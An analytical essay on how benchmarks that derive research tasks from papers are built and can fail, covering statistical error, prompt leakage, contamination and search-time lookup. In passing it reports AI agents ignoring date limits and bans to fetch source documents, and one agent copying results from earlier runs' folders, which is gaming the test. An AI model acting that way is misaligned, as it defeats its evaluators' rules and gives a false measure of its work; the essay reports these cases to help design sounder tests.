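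The calculations above also assume that the pairs are independent, but they are not. Two proposals can differ by two points only if at least one scored 1, 4 or 5. Only about 14 of the 50 proposals in the benchmark did, so nearly every pair includes one of those 14. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them could get more than a tenth of the test wrong.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for related questions, which accounts for the correlation within each group. On one reading test, the clustered error was three times the simple standard error. The *TASTE* pairs don't divide into separate groups, because each pair involves two proposals, so the method would need some adapting. If the overlap only doubled the variance, Fable 5's margin of error would grow from 10 points to 14.

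The models probably trail the researchers, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points even if every pair is independent. When Baig and colleagues removed the four most common proposals, leaving 52 pairs, the researchers' estimated agreement was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%.

### The prompt got in the way

Baig and colleagues ran each comparison both with and without the derived prompts and averaged the results. With the prompts visible, Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of the pairs from the same question. The researchers agreed with the labels on 76% of the different-question pairs and 82% of the same-question pairs.

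The models had also written short justifications, and Fable 5 classified whether each rested mainly on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Averaged over five leading models, 42% of the justifications did for pairs from the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. The models had the same instructions as the researchers, which stated that all the proposals answered their prompts well enough and should be compared on the quality of their ideas.

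Hiding the prompt raised these five models' accuracy on same-question pairs from 29% to 47% and made no difference, on average, to their accuracy on the other pairs. The prompt had been distracting them, but even without it they did no better than guessing on same-question pairs. Across all 19 models, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 14 points. Sixteen models improved, two got worse, and Opus 4.6 stayed at 31%.

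Attention to the prompt may push a model below 50% because the proposals that follow a question most closely are often the least original. In a recorded disagreement, one researcher marked down a proposal for "just executing the prompt". The five models' ratings of novelty also matched the researchers' labels fairly well, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.51, but had little relation to which proposals the models preferred. This explanation fits the results, though nobody has tested it directly.

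The way the proposals were made may have contributed. Opus 4.6 graded the drafts under instructions to penalise any that drifted from the question. The surviving drafts were all reasonably relevant, so the researchers could ignore relevance. A model could still easily compare proposals on relevance, but doing so now gave little indication of their quality.

With only 18 pairs, a 17-point gain amounts to three extra correct answers. Since each model sees the same pairs in both conditions, the error depends on how many answers changed. If b answers went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

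√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If three answers improved and none got worse, the standard error is 8.8 points and the 95% margin of error is 17 points, about as large as the gain. If six improved and three got worse, the margin is 32 points. Averaging over several models reduces the randomness in each one's answers, but it doesn't add pairs. The difference between 42% and 5% in the justifications is harder to attribute to chance, and it makes the accuracy result more believable.

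A derived prompt can therefore be useful for producing test material and harmful when it stays in the test. Checking for this is cheap, because it only requires running the same pairs with the prompt removed. (Whether a prompt gives away the answer needs different tests.)

### Starting from papers instead of proposals

Baig and colleagues collected ratings for 24 more prompts, this time derived from existing papers. They report that researchers agreed much less on these prompts, but give no figure, and they left them out of the benchmark.

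There are reasons to think papers might make worse seeds. The researchers were instructed to penalise proposals that repeat well-known published work. A question derived from a published paper could easily lead a model to propose that paper's experiment, and researchers who knew the paper would then score the proposal lower than those who did not. Gaps in knowledge of earlier work already accounted for 9% of the disagreements in the main study.

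But the extension changed at least two other things. Only four of the ten researchers took part, and the process for generating proposals was slightly different. The choice of researchers alone could matter a lot. In the main study, individual researchers' agreement with others before discussion ranged from 45% to 61%, with the four lowest averaging 46% and the four highest 60%. Some of that spread is noise, because each figure comes from a few dozen comparisons at most. Still, a group of four could easily have agreed less for reasons unrelated to the seeds.

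The choice of papers matters as well. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* took four safety papers, hid everything except the main claim of each, and had seven models propose the missing experiments. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims from one paper but only two of seven from another. Results varied more between papers than between models. With 24 prompts, a few awkward papers could lower the average noticeably.

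Baig and colleagues could partly check this without new ratings by calculating how often the same four researchers agreed on the original 45 prompts, using cases where at least two of them had judged the same proposals in different discussion pairs. If their agreement was low there too, the seeds would seem a less likely cause of the disagreement.

Separating the causes properly would take a crossed design, in which every researcher judges material from every combination of conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, sets out the statistical approach. It is called generalizability theory, and it divides the variation in scores into the parts that come from each condition and from their combinations. For *TASTE* there would be two kinds of seed and two generation processes:

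| | Original process | Revised process |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded from proposals | A₁ | A₂ |
| Seeded from papers | B₁ | B₂ |

Each symbol is the rate of agreement in its cell. The effect of the seeds is ((A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂))/2, and the effect of the process is ((A₁ − A₂) + (B₁ − B₂))/2. If A₁ − A₂ differs from B₁ − B₂, the effect of the process depends on the kind of seed. Ideally, each project would supply a matched pair of seeds, its original proposal and the resulting paper, to keep the topic the same. The same researchers would judge all four cells in random order, without knowing which was which, and follow the same rules for discussion and confidence.

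Such a study would need about 160 independent comparisons for each kind of seed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 68% to 53%. The original 45 prompts gave about 60 comparisons with strong confidence after discussion, so each kind of seed would need roughly 120 prompts. Matching the seeds should reduce that number, but the size of the reduction depends on how strongly agreement on a proposal correlates with agreement on its paper.

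### One model in several jobs

Opus 4.6 wrote questions, wrote all the proposals and did most of the filtering. An obvious worry is that it would then have an advantage on the test, but it scored 45%, the second-lowest result of the 19. With a margin of 10 points, that is consistent with guessing. A preference for its own writing could not have helped much in any case, because it wrote both proposals in every pair. (Self-bias is a bigger concern when a model answers tasks that it wrote.)

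The low score doesn't show that the filtering was harmless, because Opus 4.6 had already removed the drafts it rated worst, leaving those that were hardest for it to tell apart. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a related effect when they used a model to remove the test questions that were easy for it. Every model's score fell, most of all for models built on the one that did the filtering, and the ranking became unstable. The comparison is loose because Opus 4.6 removed weak proposals rather than easy pairs, but filtering may have made the test unusually hard for this model and its close relatives.

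The other risk is that Opus 4.6 threw out proposals that the researchers would have liked. Other studies give some reason to worry about this:

- In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts preferred research questions based on what the papers' authors had actually asked, while model judges preferred questions written by GPT-5.5.
- *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that models rated almost every idea as acceptable, while experts were harsh on the weak ones. Models also rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones.
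- Model judges did somewhat better in *Ideation Arena* (2026), where 14 of them matched expert preferences about the overall quality of proposals between 60% and 73% of the time.

*TASTE* offers little evidence that the filtering worked. In a separate comparison, Baig and colleagues found that researchers preferred the filtered proposals about half the time over ones that Opus 4.6 had written without the elaborate process. But the researchers, who did not discuss their choices or rate their confidence, agreed with each other only about half the time, so the comparison could have missed a real improvement.

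The filtering also favoured proposals that resembled the human seeds. A language model compared each draft with all 93 human proposals and scored its closest match from 1 (a different area of safety) to 5 (the same project). The agent that chose the final three proposals for each question used this score as a sign of quality. The model writing the drafts saw summaries of only two human proposals, neither related to the question, so it could not simply copy the original. Baig and colleagues thought selecting for similarity improved the proposals but acknowledged that it made them less novel.

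An unusual but excellent idea was therefore less likely to reach the researchers. The instructions also required ideas to be useful to Anthropic and ruled out most work on the inner mechanisms of models. Even the researchers' top score, a 5, was defined as an idea worthy of a Fellows Program mentor. A model could have sound judgement about other kinds of safety research and get no credit for it.

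The selection also produced few excellent proposals. Only 14% of the researchers' scores were a 4 or a 5, so *TASTE* has limited material for testing whether a model can recognise outstanding work. In an earlier blind trial, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from a different AI process into a real selection round for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, though nobody noticed that a model had written them.

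Both design risks could be checked by showing researchers a random sample of rejected drafts alongside the chosen ones and having another company's model write and filter some proposals. If the rejected drafts scored just as well, the filtering would have narrowed the test without improving it.

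## Can the prompt give away the paper's answer?

A generator model has read the paper's result before it writes the prompt. The original researchers didn't know the result and had to work out which observations mattered and what might explain them. If the result shapes the prompt's wording, the tested model gets help the researchers didn't have, and its score becomes a poor guide to how it would handle a new problem.

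Consider an invented study. Its authors notice that a language model gets different scores on two copies of the same multiple-choice test. After ruling out several explanations, they find that the model favours whichever answer option comes first, so it does better on the copy that puts more of the right answers in first place. A generator model could turn this study into any of these prompts:

- Leaky: "Language models may favour the first answer option on multiple-choice tests. Reorder the options and measure how often a model picks the first one."
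- Balanced: "A language model gets different scores on two copies of the same multiple-choice test. Find out why."
- Too vague: "How trustworthy are tests of language models?"

The leaky prompt leaves the tested model nothing to do except run the experiment. Hindsight can enter a prompt in at least five ways:

| Route | Leaky wording | More neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Study position bias" | "Study the differences in scores" |
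| Presupposition | "Why do models favour the first option?" | "Why do the scores differ?" |
| Named variable | "Change the order of the options" | "Change whatever you think might matter" |
| Suggested metric | "Report how often the model picks option A" | "Report the evidence for your explanation" |
| Choice of puzzle | "The copies differ only in the order of their options" | "The scores differ between copies" |

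A generator model that has instructions not to state the conclusion can obey them and still leak it through any of the last four.

The choice of puzzle is the hardest giveaway to remove. At the start, the invented team probably had a dozen oddities to look into. Perhaps the model also did worse on long questions, or refused to answer some. The paper covers the oddity that produced a result, so a prompt that repeats it makes the choice for the tested model. Even the balanced prompt does this. That is acceptable in a test of designing experiments, but it would invalidate a test of finding problems worth studying.

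### The cost of a vague prompt

But removing every hint makes the prompt so vague that a fair response can score nothing. An excellent study of tests with wrong answer keys would be one such response.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how vague questions affect agents that search the web and write research reports. They took questions from three benchmarks, including one that draws its questions from survey papers, and had a model remove or blur details. In one question, "NSAIDs" became "pain relievers" and "COX-2 inhibitors" became "enzyme inhibitors". Three agents answered both versions, and a judge model graded every answer against the criteria for the original question. Losing even one key detail, such as the scope or a technical term, significantly lowered the scores. The cited sources supported the agents' claims about as well as before,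 but the answers no longer matched the original question.

Someone removing leaks is also likely to delete technical terms. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), a benchmark of 51 chemistry and materials papers, therefore instructs its checkers that the question must not contain anything from the paper's hypothesis, but must be specific enough for a reader to tell which research area it belongs to. The instructions use the example of a proposal to replace barium chloride with barium sulphate. The background can mention the chloride, which is the existing method, but not the sulphate.

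For some papers, any prompt specific enough to lead to the main idea also gives it away. This happens, for example, when a paper's main contribution was to ask whether the order of the options matters. It is probably better to leave such papers out, just as Baig and colleagues left out questions for *TASTE* that leaked a proposal's key insight.

### Keeping the method out of the task

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate defence. Its 90 tasks come from papers in the Nature family of journals. An agent receives a dataset and a goal, such as identifying genes linked to cancer, and tries to match or beat the paper's best score. The paper's method must stay hidden from the agent, and the benchmark's makers protect it with what they call an information firewall.

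The task includes only files that a solver would need whatever method they chose. Raw data qualifies, but the original authors' preprocessing doesn't, because it could reveal what they planned to do with the data. The instructions also have to conceal which paper the task came from.

A language model agent carries out each of the three building stages. A separate review follows each stage, and a person confirms the most important corrections. The first review checks for papers that should not have passed the initial filter. The second compares the paper, the code and the downloaded files, and removes files that leak the method. The third runs 36 automated checks on the finished task, including the firewall, and the system repairs and rechecks the task until it passes.

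The agent that writes the task can work from a stored record instead of rereading the paper, which partly separates the model that reads the paper from the model that writes the prompt. However, the record includes the paper's core algorithm and its best score, so the writer still has the information it is supposed to hide. A stricter version would give the writer only the facts that were available before the study, but hindsight could then influence the model that chose those facts.

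About 160 tasks passed all these reviews, but only 90 remained after the next step, in which agents attempted them. Claude Opus 4.6's first attempts exposed some tasks where the test data revealed the answers and others where a simple formula produced them exactly. The makers then gave agents the source papers as well and checked whether each task supported the paper's method. They dropped 45 tasks at this point and repaired 17, because of problems that included leakage, missing data and faulty scoring. They acknowledge that in a few of the remaining tasks the inputs are still closely tied to the answers.

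*NatureBench* does not measure the firewall's effect on its own. In the closest comparison, Opus 4.6 unexpectedly did worse with the paper. It beat the published result or came within 5% of it on 41 tasks without the paper but only 30 with it. The instructions also differed, since an agent with the paper had to reproduce its method faithfully, which often meant heavier computation within the same four hours. A fairer test would supply the paper and leave the agent free to ignore it.

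Indirect evidence also suggests that naming the paper's broad family of methods in the prompt might raise the rate at which agents match the published result by several percentage points. Agents that happened to choose the same family as the paper matched the result in 37.7% of runs, compared with 29.6% for the others. However, this difference may arise because agents chose the paper's family more often on easier tasks.

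### Separating the question from the criteria

An easier defence is to build the prompt and the answer key from different parts of the paper. In *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model divides each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. The goal and background supply the question, and the method and experiments supply a reference answer, which guides the grading criteria.

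To measure leakage, Wang, Lu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its criteria and asked whether it could infer each criterion from the question alone. It could do so for 3.7% of the criteria in their main dataset. The figure was 19.2% for ResearchQA, a benchmark derived from surveys, and 31.3% for the research goals that Goel and colleagues extracted from machine learning papers.

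These figures probably reflect a real difference, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the *PaperGym* criteria, so a check by another model would be more convincing. It wrote some of the candidate criteria from the question alone, so the 3.7% rate is surprisingly low and suggests that the judge interpreted "directly inferred" quite strictly. The datasets also differ in subject and purpose.

Overlap between the question and the criteria is not always a mistake. One goal from Goel and colleagues is to design a system that improves the documentation language models rely on when they use software tools. The goal requires the system to be fully automated and to work for a large number of tools, and the first five of the ten criteria check requirements like these. Checking that a plan follows its instructions is reasonable, but a model can meet such criteria largely by repeating the instructions.

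Leakage could account for much, but not all, of the difference in scores between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.1 met 61.7% of the criteria on the machine learning goals and 36.6% on *PaperGym*'s test of new methods, a gap of 25 points. If it met all of the 31.3% of machine learning criteria that the judge considered leaked, it would have met (61.7 − 31.3) / (100 − 31.3), or about 44%, of the others. Leakage would then explain at most about 17 points of the gap, and the remainder would have to come from other differences, such as harder criteria.

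### Hindsight in the introduction

Dividing a paper by section works only if the sections used for the question don't reveal the result. Introductions can reveal it because researchers usually finish them after they know how the study turned out. They may stress the problem their method happened to solve and leave out others that seemed just as pressing before the study.

A small experiment on research taste, meaning judgement about which projects are worth doing, suggests this could matter. The researchers collected 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. A judge model then read about two projects at a time and picked the better one. The researchers turned its choices into a ranking and calculated how well it correlated with the citation ranking.

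In the main test, the judge received a paragraph on each paper's core approach, which a model had extracted from the abstract with instructions to omit the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several weaker models were about equally ineffective as judges. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received each paper's full introduction and methods sections, the correlation rose to 0.525. The researchers noted that these sections often discuss results and include analysis done afterwards.

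Much else differed between the two conditions:

- The full sections are many times longer and explain the technical details.
- They include the authors' case for why the work is important, which may help a judge even if it contains no results.
- They make a paper easier to recognise, and a model from late 2025 may well have trained on these papers and on later work that cites them.

The researchers partly checked the first of these. For 25 of the papers, they replaced the short paragraph with a summary of 300 to 400 words covering the methods and formulas. The model that wrote the summaries had to leave out anything that depended on the results and describe benefits as "hypothesized". The extra detail did not help much, so length and technical content are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The other possible explanations are leaked results, the authors' own arguments and recognition of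 the paper, and the experiment can't separate them.

The correlation is also imprecise. With 38 papers, a value of 0.525 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.72. A cleaner experiment would give the judge the full introduction and methods in one condition and, in the other, the same text without the sentences that depend on the results.

### Questions written after the news

Researchers who test forecasting have studied the same problem in more depth. Waiting for events is slow, so they often have a model write questions from news articles about past events, using only questions that someone could have asked beforehand. The article corresponds to the source paper, and the outcome is the answer. The answers are usually short, which makes leaks easier to count.

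In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) use the analogy of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. The answer can therefore be inferred from the fact that someone can already grade the question, even though the wording doesn't reveal it.

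Questions from news articles also tend to be too specific. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this before the event, so a forecaster who knows where the questions come from can safely answer yes. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific, though they call this judgement subjective.

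They then tested how well a model that knew nothing about the events could answer from such clues alone. They trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any articles. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, its accuracy was as high as 80%. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer generator model and better prompts, its accuracy fell to 55%, still well above chance. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for two forecasting sites, it got 55% and 59%, where guessing gets 50%.

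Something similar could happen with papers. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none. If a model is given the derived prompt "Does the order of the options affect scores?" and infers that the question probably came from a published paper, it could reasonably answer yes before doing any work.

### How well do leak filters work?

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to make forecasting questions. DeepSeek v3 writes up to three questions from a news article. Llama-4-Maverick then checks them against the article, picks the best one, looks for wording that reveals the answer and replaces it with more general wording.

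DeepSeek v3 had explicit instructions not to reveal the answers, but over 40% of the selected questions contained the exact answer. Llama-4-Maverick eliminated about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest. Of 157,260 questions, at least 63,000 must have leaked the answer, yet the leak-fixing stage discarded only 6,760. The great majority of leaky questions were therefore fixable.

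When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 of the questions without filtering out leaks, it got worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for giveaways. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better. This is the clearest evidence that leakage affects results, but it concerns training. In a benchmark, leaks would be more likely to raise scores.

Llama-4-Maverick provides a second check for leaks, but it is also given the answer, because an editor needs it to recognise a leak. A writer that was never given the answer could not leak it. A search for exact words has a narrower limitation, since it would catch "Yulia Svyrydenko" in a question about Ukraine's next prime minister but miss a description that fits only her.

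*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses a similar word search. Its 144 research questions come from networks of linked topics, and the search looks for the titles of topics that an agent is supposed to discover. It found eight leaks, excluding titles that are also ordinary words. In the invented study, this search would flag "position bias" but miss "Report how often the model picks option A".

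*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) checks for both leaks and missing information. A judge model reads the news articles that a forecaster will receive with a question, and reports whether they contain enough evidence for a sensible forecast and whether they leak the outcome. This covers the articles and not the wording of the question, but both checks would also suit derived prompts, since a filter that looks only for leaks tends to favour vague prompts.

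### A simple test for leakage

One can test a prompt directly by asking a model to predict the paper's main finding from the prompt alone, without running any experiments. Some findings are easy to guess, so the result needs a baseline, such as a neutral statement of the topic. The leakage score L is then

L = r(prompt) − r(topic),

where r is the share of attempts in which the model recovers the finding.

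*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) shows why a leakage rate needs a baseline. It examined a benchmark in which agents read a bug report and locate the file responsible. The file's name or path appeared word for word in 63 of 199 reports from the benchmark (31.7%) and in 57 of 199 comparable reports from outside it (28.6%). People who report bugs often name the file, so the benchmark's rate was close to normal, though without the comparison it would look like serious leakage.

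For the invented study, the neutral statement might be "Study how language models answer multiple-choice questions." Suppose a model makes 100 attempts with each text, giving a single prediction each time, and recovers the finding in 20 attempts from the neutral statement. The other numbers might be:

| Prompt | Attempts that recover the finding | L | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 95 | +75 points | 9 points |
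| Balanced | 35 | +15 points | 12 points |
| Too vague | 4 | −16 points | 9 points |

The leaky prompt clearly fails. The balanced prompt's 15 points are harder to interpret, because any useful description of a problem makes its solution easier to guess. A researcher who doesn't know the result could write a prompt about the same puzzle to estimate how much help is normal. If that prompt scored +12, the balanced one would look fine.

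The vague prompt has the lowest L of the three but is the worst choice, so a low score isn't enough to make a prompt good. The test also needs a check that the prompt still specifies the right problem.

The neutral statement can also distort the result. If the generator model writes it, the same hindsight may affect its wording, raising r(topic) and hiding a leak. If the statement is far too broad, r(topic) falls and a prompt that leaks nothing appears to leak. When r(topic) is already 90%, L can't exceed 10 points, but a finding that easy to guess makes a poor answer key anyway.

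The test checks only whether the prompt reveals the finding. A prompt could reveal the whole experimental design and still get a low score, which would matter in *Idea2Plan*, where the rubric covers the plan. Repeating the test for each part of the answer key would fix this. A stronger model may also use hints that a weaker one missed, so benchmark makers would need to rerun the test as models improve. If the model has memorized the paper, a specific prompt may trigger recall, and L will then mix recall with leakage. Using a model older than the paper, as Paleka and colleagues did with their 2021 model, avoids this.

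Discarding every prompt that fails could change what the benchmark covers. *Measurement-First Auditing* removed 98 of 199 pairs of bug reports because at least one report in each pair named the file. The remaining benchmark reports were much shorter than the removed ones (172 words compared with 328) and came from a different mix of software projects. Rewriting leaky prompts preserves more of the original range, but the new versions need testing too.

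## Is a task held out if its source paper is public?

A prompt can have no leaks in its wording and still test memory, because the finding behind a new question may have been public for years. The tested model can get the answer without doing any research in three ways:

- Contamination: it learned the finding in training.
- Source lookup: it finds the paper online during the test.
- Overlap between training and test sets: its developers trained it on other questions from the same paper or a closely related one.

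A defence against one of these may not work against the others. For example, a paper published last week can't be in the training data of a model released last year, but the model can find it in seconds if it has web access.

### Choosing papers by date

The usual defence against contamination is to choose papers that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has five tasks built this way. In each, an agent receives a paper's code with the paper's own method removed, and tries to beat the older methods that remain.

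Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that four conferences had singled out in 2025. The leading models at the time, including GPT-5, had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so they considered only conferences whose proceedings came out after January 2025. When they checked arXiv for earlier versions, two of their five papers had appeared there in October 2024, only about three weeks after the cutoff. Some conferences also post submissions online during peer review, so a paper can be public before its arXiv date.

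The selection probably kept the papers out of GPT-5's training data. Garikaparthi and colleagues then ran two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, on the same tasks. Both came out after all five papers, so the September 2024 cutoff doesn't rule out that they trained on them. Any fixed set of papers eventually has this problem. It also distorts comparisons, because newer models are more likely to have trained on the answers and may look like better researchers than they are. *RATIO* is stricter, using only papers published after the release of every model it tests, but models released later could still have trained on those papers.

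How much a memory of the paper helps depends on the task. An agent that remembers the finding already knows what to conclude in *FIRE-Bench*, but in *ResearchGym* it would still have to turn the remembered method into working code. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested something close to this when they gave a GPT-5 agent a short description of the source paper's core idea. The agent averaged 53% of the published result with the hint and 39% without it, but the hinted figure comes from a single run per task, and results varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance. None of the hinted runs beat the older methods. A vague memory may therefore help little on these tasks, though a model that remembered the code itself would gain more.

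*ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for academic research agents, also found little sign of contamination. Gemini's research agent did about as well on papers published after the model's release as on the full set, or slightly better. But the newer papers may have been easier, and the agent could search for them anyway.

### Asking a model what it remembers

Some researchers check for contamination by asking the model. When seven models tried to predict the missing experiments from four safety papers, the researchers asked each model whether it recognised the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 said they recognised "Alignment Pretraining", so the researchers marked that paper as memorised.

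A reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which had both reported remembering the paper, could not have seen it in training. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and Sonnet 4.6 had a training cutoff of May 2025. It was also odd that the much stronger Fable 5 reported no memory of the paper. The researchers acknowledged publishing the wrong cutoff dates and thought the two models had probably hallucinated their memories.

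They then gave each model a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. "Alignment Pretraining" has six authors, and no model could name any of them. "Conditional Misalignment" has five, and three models named four of them. But those four, unlike the fifth, had also worked on a well-known earlier paper on a related subject. For the remaining two papers, the only correct guesses were "Li" and "Wang", which are common surnames. The reader doubted that any of the models had memorised any of the papers, and the researchers agreed that memory did not explain their results.

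A model's claim to recognise a paper is weak evidence, and so is its denial. It can know a finding from a later paper's introduction without connecting it to the original title. Other probes have similar weaknesses:

| Question to the model | Other explanations for a success | What a failure does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Do you recognise this paper? | The model imagines that it does | It knows the finding from elsewhere |
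| Who wrote it? | The authors wrote related papers or have common names | It remembers the results but not the names |
| How does this task description continue? | The text is predictable | It knows the paper but has never seen the task |
| What did the paper find? | The title makes the finding easy to guess | Different wording would trigger the memory |

The last question is the most useful, because the score depends on whether the model has learned the findings. The reader suggested giving a model the title and authors, asking for as many details as possible, and comparing its answers with those of a model trained before the paper was published. The older model's answers show how much a model can guess without training on the paper.

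A newer model may simply be better at guessing, though. To allow for that, one could add a group of papers that neither model can have seen. Let N₁ and O₁ be the shares of findings that the newer and older models recover from papers published between their two cutoffs, and N₂ and O₂ the shares for papers published after both. The estimated effect of memory is

M = (N₁ − O₁) − (N₂ − O₂).

Suppose the newer model recovers 50% of the findings from the first group and 30% from the second, while the older model recovers 25% and 20%. The newer model's lead is 25 points on papers it may have seen and 10 points on papers it can't have seen, so M is 15 points. This assumes that better guessing helps equally in both groups, which is more plausible if the papers cover similar subjects.

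### Looking up the paper

After some models ignored the date limit in *ReportBench* and retrieved the source survey, Li and colleagues told models not to cite it. A model could still open the survey and copy references from it without citing it. The scores suggest that this was not widespread, because copied references would nearly all have matched the survey's, and well under half of even the most precise agent's references did.

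*TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and organise the papers behind a survey, recorded 119 retrievals of the source survey in 504 runs. Qwen's agent made 77 of these in 72 runs, so it must have retrieved the survey more than once in at least one run. The other six agents made 42 retrievals in 432 runs, so they found the survey in at most one run in ten. Most of the retrievals came from the weakest agents, so finding the survey does not guarantee a good score.

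The rate was much higher when the task was to write the survey. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked whether each system's output drew substantially on the human-written survey used as its reference. They found that it did in 93 of 197 outputs from research agents, 46 of 665 from specialised survey-writing systems, and 2 of 200 from plain language models. An agent's lead over a plain model on such a test may therefore come partly from reading the source.

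*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), which compares agents' reports with expert-level Wikipedia articles, banned the use of Wikipedia. Some agents used it anyway, so the benchmark discards statements that cite the original article before measuring how much of that article a report covers. This doesn't catch agents that use the article without citing it. Perplexity's agent cited the original article at a relatively high rate and scored poorly, while an agent running on GPT-5 rarely cited it and scored well.

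### How much does lookup raise scores?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the effect on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished pages that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain a question or its context, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches they could inspect.

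The agent found the answers online to nearly a quarter of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. Its accuracy was 19% at the step where it found the answer and 79% one step later. Pages that had the question but not the answer did not consistently help. A derived prompt's source paper normally counts as a page with the answer, because it states the finding.

The effect on whole benchmarks was smaller, up to 4%. One reason is that many agents could already answer the questions. Gemini's research agent opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam collection, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers had little room to help. On a difficult research task, where agents often fail without help, the same rate of lookup could raise scores far more.

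PubMedQA is the closest match to derived prompts, because its questions come from the abstracts of biomedical papers. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the PubMed database, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA. An agent restricted to academic sources avoids exam websites but easily finds the papers that the questions came from.

Earlier work looked for this kind of leakage by matching web addresses to sites that host benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found this unreliable. When the agent's search returned such an address, its accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. A page that mentions a benchmark may not contain its answers, which can also appear in forum posts that don't name the benchmark. Their own method assumes that questions with and without leaked answers are equally hard, but questions that people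 discuss online may be easier to begin with.

### Blocking the source

Instructions are not enough, so some benchmarks restrict what agents can reach. Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 web addresses for their five tasks, 32 per source paper. The list covers arXiv, mirror sites, conference proceedings, code repositories and the authors' own pages. They also set a date limit on the search tool, which they report as October 2024 in one place and 31 December 2024 in another. With the later date, the filter would let through both source papers that appeared in October, and only the blocklist would stop an agent from finding them.

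Date filters can also let through information from after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found this with both Google and DuckDuckGo in searches for evidence about past forecasting questions. This can happen because a page's owner can update it without changing its original date. Frozen copies of the web might avoid the problem, but the study did not test them.

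*BioStudyBench* (2026), which derives tasks from recent biomedical studies, has stricter controls. Agents need to read earlier literature to understand the data, so the benchmark limits their search instead of removing it:

- Agents have no general web search, and can reach only approved sites for data and software.
- The literature tools apply the cutoff to each query, then check the date of every result again.
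- They remove links to later papers that cite a result, since those could describe the study's findings.
- Each task blocks the source paper's identifiers and its publisher's pages.

The second date check exists because databases often record a missing day and month as 1 January, which can make a December paper appear eleven months older than it is. Across 17,429 tool calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. This is a strong result, but the count would miss a record whose date is still wrong after the check, or an early description of the study under another title.

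A cutoff date in the prompt is a much weaker safeguard. *ADRA-Bank* added one, and retrieval accuracy went only from 25.18% to 25.27%. The paper concludes that access to later papers makes a negligible difference. But the agents may have ignored the date, as some did in *ReportBench*, in which case the experiment compared two nearly identical conditions.

The answer can even be on the agent's own computer. In early runs of *ResearchGym*, an agent couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the file system, found the folders of five earlier runs and copied results from one of them. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed this before the final runs. *BioStudyBench* gives each run only its own files and stores the source paper's findings elsewhere.

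### Training and test questions from related papers

Developers increasingly use derived prompts to train models as well as to test them. If they split the questions at random, some papers will almost inevitably supply questions to both the training and test sets. Suppose each paper yields three questions and 80% of all questions go into training. For any test question, the chance that neither of the other two questions from its paper is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So 96% of test questions share a paper with a training question. This is why *SciEGQA* splits its questions by document.

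Splitting by document still leaves closely related papers on both sides of the split. Authors often follow a conference paper with a longer journal version, and the next paper from the same group usually restates the earlier result. Surveys overlap too. In *TaxoBench*, agents retrieved another of the benchmark's surveys 2,542 times when it was a legitimate reference for the task. A model trained on one survey's reference list would have an advantage on surveys that share its references.

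*ResearchGym* contains a mild example of overlap between practice and test tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues used three practice tasks to tune their agent's prompts and tools. One comes from a paper on adapting image-and-text models during use by reducing entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One of the five test tasks also involves adapting such models during use, and every method the agents proposed for it relied on reducing entropy. The overlap is unlikely to be the cause, because the agents did not train on the practice task and the existing methods in the code are a more obvious influence. But if a developer had trained a model on that practice task, the model's score on the test task would be hard to interpret.

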